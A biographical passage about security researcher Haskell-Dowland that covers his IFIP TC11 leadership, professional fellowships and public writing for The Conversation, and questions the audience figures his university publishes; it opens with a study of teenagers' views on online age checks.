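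The teenagers wanted better protection online but doubted that age checks would help. They found the checks cumbersome and easy to get around, and worried about what would happen to their personal information. Some of the methods under discussion use face recognition or digital identity documents. The teenagers also thought that maturity might be a better guide than age to what young people are ready to see, and that a ban could make the material more tempting.

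They accepted that restrictions could suit younger children, but worried about losing their own right to look for information. They expected to come across sexual material sooner or later, so they preferred education that would prepare them for it. They also wanted the companies that provide pornography to meet higher ethical standards.

Interviews with such a small group can show why teenagers object to age checks, but not how common each view is. The study also did not test whether the checks are easy to get around. It was still timely, because Australia was about to extend age checks to many more websites. In an article that NZCity republished, the researchers explained that new industry codes would require "appropriate age assurance" from 27 December 2025 but largely let websites choose the method. They argued that the public debate had paid little attention to the young people affected.

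## Professional bodies and public writing, 2004 to 2026

Haskell-Dowland's work for professional bodies began in 2004, the year he finished his doctorate. That April he joined the British Computer Society (BCS) and the committee of its South West branch. In August he became secretary of a working group on managing information security. The group belongs to Technical Committee 11 (TC11) of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a federation of national computing societies. He has chaired TC11 since 2022.

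### What TC11 and its working group do

IFIP has 13 technical committees, each responsible for a field such as software, education or artificial intelligence. TC11 covers security and privacy. IFIP dates the founding of TC11 to 1984, but *IFIP Technical Committee 11 Security and Privacy Protection in Information Processing Systems*, by Rannenberg, von Solms and Strous, gives 1983.

IFIP TC11 says it aims to make information processing more trustworthy and to give specialists a forum. Its 14 working groups cover subjects such as digital forensics, identity management and the protection of critical infrastructure. In an Austrian Computer Society report, IFIP TC11 (2025) lists only two main activities, its annual conference and the journal *Computers & Security*. Haskell-Dowland sits on the journal's editorial board.

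The conference is SEC, where he and Furnell presented the keystroke trial in 2004. It moves to a different host each year and is fairly small. The provisional programme for 2025, in Maribor, Slovenia, had 28 papers and three keynote speakers. The 2026 conference was in Perth in June, with ECU as partner.

He is secretary of Working Group 11.1, which dates from 1985. Its charter, IFIP TC11's *WG11.1*, starts from the idea that senior managers are increasingly answerable for the security of their information systems, much as they are for their finances. Because managers who aren't specialists need to judge whether their systems are secure, the group promotes methods of measuring an organisation's security and explaining the result in terms managers can understand. It also studies new threats, the effects of new hardware and software, and ways for security managers to check how well they are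 doing.

IFIP TC11's *Factsheet WG 11.1 Information Security Management* (2023) lists 36 members in 14 countries, including Furnell. Members must present a paper or help to organise a meeting at least once every three years, or risk losing their place.

### From secretary to chair

Haskell-Dowland has been secretary of the working group for 22 years, and for much of that time he has also been listed as its webmaster. In 2023 he was completing his sixth term. IFIP's bylaws (2025) limit a working group's chair to two three-year terms but set no limit for its secretary, so he has stayed while the chairs have changed. TC11 directs people who want to join a working group to that group's secretary. He also belongs to Working Group 11.12, on the human aspects of security.

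IFIP gave him its Silver Core award in 2010. Under the current bylaws, the award recognises significant achievements that further IFIP's aims, and selectors consider a person's roles in IFIP, time in those roles, meeting attendance, and the events they organised or edited proceedings for. The rules may have been different in 2010, since they now restrict the award to odd-numbered years. By 2010 he had been secretary for six years, and he has also co-edited the proceedings of one of the working group's conferences.

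In June 2017 he became coordinator of all TC11's working groups. CSCAN lists the appointment as ongoing, but IFIP TC11's *Your Team @ TC11* now names Lynn Futcher as coordinator. Haskell-Dowland also represents the Australian Computer Society (ACS) on the committee, according to IFIP TC11's *Membership categories*. Each national society in IFIP may have one such representative.

He became chair in 2022, apparently succeeding Furnell, whom the ICISSP security conference identified as chair in 2021. CSCAN gives Haskell-Dowland's term as 2022 to 2025, but TC11's list of officers and IFIP's *General Assembly*, the membership list of its governing body, both still listed him as chair in 2026.

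Both lists have been updated. IFIP's list includes Don Passey as chair of the Technical Assembly, a post that David Kreps held until 2025, and TC11's has a different secretary from the one in the committee's report for Austria. The bylaws allow a committee chair a second three-year term, so Haskell-Dowland has probably begun one. If so, it should end in 2028.

IFIP's president appoints the committee's chair on the committee's recommendation. The chair appoints the heads of the working groups on the committee's advice. He also sits with the other committee chairs in the Technical Assembly, which approves new working groups and can close or redirect existing ones, according to IFIP's *Technical Assembly*. As chair, he is also a member of the General Assembly, which sets the committee's budget.

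Edith Cowan University credits him with "a pivotal role in shaping global cyber security policy and practice" through such organisations, but names no policy or standard that he helped to shape. TC11 hopes to influence policy and standards, though it works mainly by bringing researchers together and publishing their work. The post is better evidence of his standing among security researchers than of influence on governments.

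### The committee's view of security in 2021

Haskell-Dowland was the second of 26 authors on a chapter about TC11's field, in a book on IFIP's research. Furnell was first, and several others have led working groups. In *Information security and privacy*, Furnell, Haskell-Dowland and colleagues (2021) argue that technology has changed faster than the attention paid to protecting it. Consumers and businesses struggle to keep their systems and software up to date, and each new product adds to the work.

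Their main example is the move to cloud services and the internet of things, which often gathers data into very large collections. Data protection laws differ between countries, and a merger or takeover can suddenly change which laws apply to stored data. A company might choose a storage provider because it is in the same country, only for a foreign firm to buy the provider. Another country's laws might then apply, even though the data had not moved.

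Furnell and colleagues look at security from technical, organisational and human perspectives, and use the committee's working groups to show what researchers are doing in each area. Haskell-Dowland's keystroke research fits this approach because it covered users' attitudes as well as the technology. The chapter is a survey by people who work in the field, so it is a guide to their priorities rather than an independent assessment of the committee's achievements.

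### Fellowships and other memberships

Haskell-Dowland served on the BCS South West committee and was its webmaster until he left for Australia in 2016. He has since become active in Australian professional bodies. The table gives the dates of his main memberships.

| Body | Joined | Later grade |
|---|---|---|
| BCS | April 2004 | Fellow, September 2010 |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | August 2015 | Senior member, April 2016 |
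| ACS | Senior member, December 2016 | Fellow, December 2024 |
| Australian Information Security Association | September 2019 | Fellow, April 2021 |

These grades recognise different things. A BCS fellowship is a senior grade of membership for people with standing in computing. The Australian Information Security Association, a more specialised body, made him a fellow 19 months after he joined. Since 2013 he has also been a fellow of Britain's Higher Education Academy, which recognises university teaching.

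According to ECU, the ACS fellowship is for "distinguished contributions" to information and communication technology in Australia. ECU also announced his induction into the Hall of Fame of the society, which has more than 49,500 members. In announcing the honour, ECU cited his media appearances, talks and committee work but did not single out any research. Haskell-Dowland linked it to more than 20 years of service to professional bodies, in local branches, on national committees and internationally. He has been a member of the ACS Cyber Security Committee.

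His ACS membership also includes professional certification under a scheme connected to IFIP. IFIP's International Professional Practice Partnership sets standards for computing professionals and accredits national societies to certify people who meet them. One of its aims is to help national societies trust qualifications from other countries.

In 2018 and 2019, Haskell-Dowland sat on a selection panel for the Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of research outside medicine. He has reviewed applications to several of the council's other schemes since 2019, and has also reviewed applications for South Africa's National Research Foundation.

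CSCAN credits him with 33 edited books. Sixteen are titled as conference proceedings, and another twelve belong to a series of *Advances* volumes on networks, computing and related subjects. The total therefore reflects his long involvement in organising conferences more than textbook writing.

### Writing for The Conversation

Haskell-Dowland also writes for The Conversation, a news site where academics write the articles and journalists edit them. He began in 2017 and wrote much more often from 2020.

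In April 2020, when the pandemic had closed many campuses, he wrote about supervising exams remotely, the problem he had worked on with e-Invigilator. In July 2021 he discussed Australia's exposure to ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. That October he wrote about Ego4D, a Facebook project that used first-person video to train AI. In March 2023 he covered the AI tools that Google and Microsoft were adding to their office software and how criminals could use them.

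AI is also the subject of a project planned for 2027. Edith Cowan University lists Haskell-Dowland on a grant of A$5,000 from the Australia Africa Universities Network to work with rural communities in Australia and Africa on fairer access to digital technology.

ECU has rewarded his public writing several times. CSCAN lists him as the university's most prolific author for The Conversation in each year from 2020 to 2023. He also wrote the site's most widely read article by an ECU researcher in 2019 and won a Vice-Chancellor's award for research communication in 2022. Most of these prizes compare him with ECU colleagues, but his profile at The Conversation places him among its 50 leading authors of all time in Australia and New Zealand, and in the top ten for 2021. The wording suggests a ranking by readership.

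### How large is the audience?

ECU and other organisations that publish his profile also give his audience totals. The first column of figures covers newspapers, radio and television, and the second covers his articles in The Conversation.

| Where the figures appear | Approximate date | People reached through the media | Readers of his articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conversation | 2022 | Over 1.5 billion | Over 3 million |
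| CSCAN | 2024 | Over 3 billion | Over 3 million |
| Edith Cowan University, fellowship announcement | December 2024 or soon after | Over 3 billion | Almost 4 million |
| Edith Cowan University, profile on Scimex | October 2025 | Over 3 billion | Over 4 million |
| Edith Cowan University, staff page | 2026 | Over 4 billion | Over 4 million |

Neither ECU nor the other publishers explain how they arrived at these numbers. Four billion is about half the world's population, so it is very unlikely that so many different people saw or heard him. More likely, somebody added up the potential audiences of every outlet that quoted him. That method counts the same person again for each appearance and includes people who bought the newspaper but never read the article.

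The readership figure is more believable, because a website can count how often people open an article, and The Conversation lets other sites republish its work, which can add many readers. But four million probably refers to views, not separate people, since anyone who read five of his articles could be counted five times.
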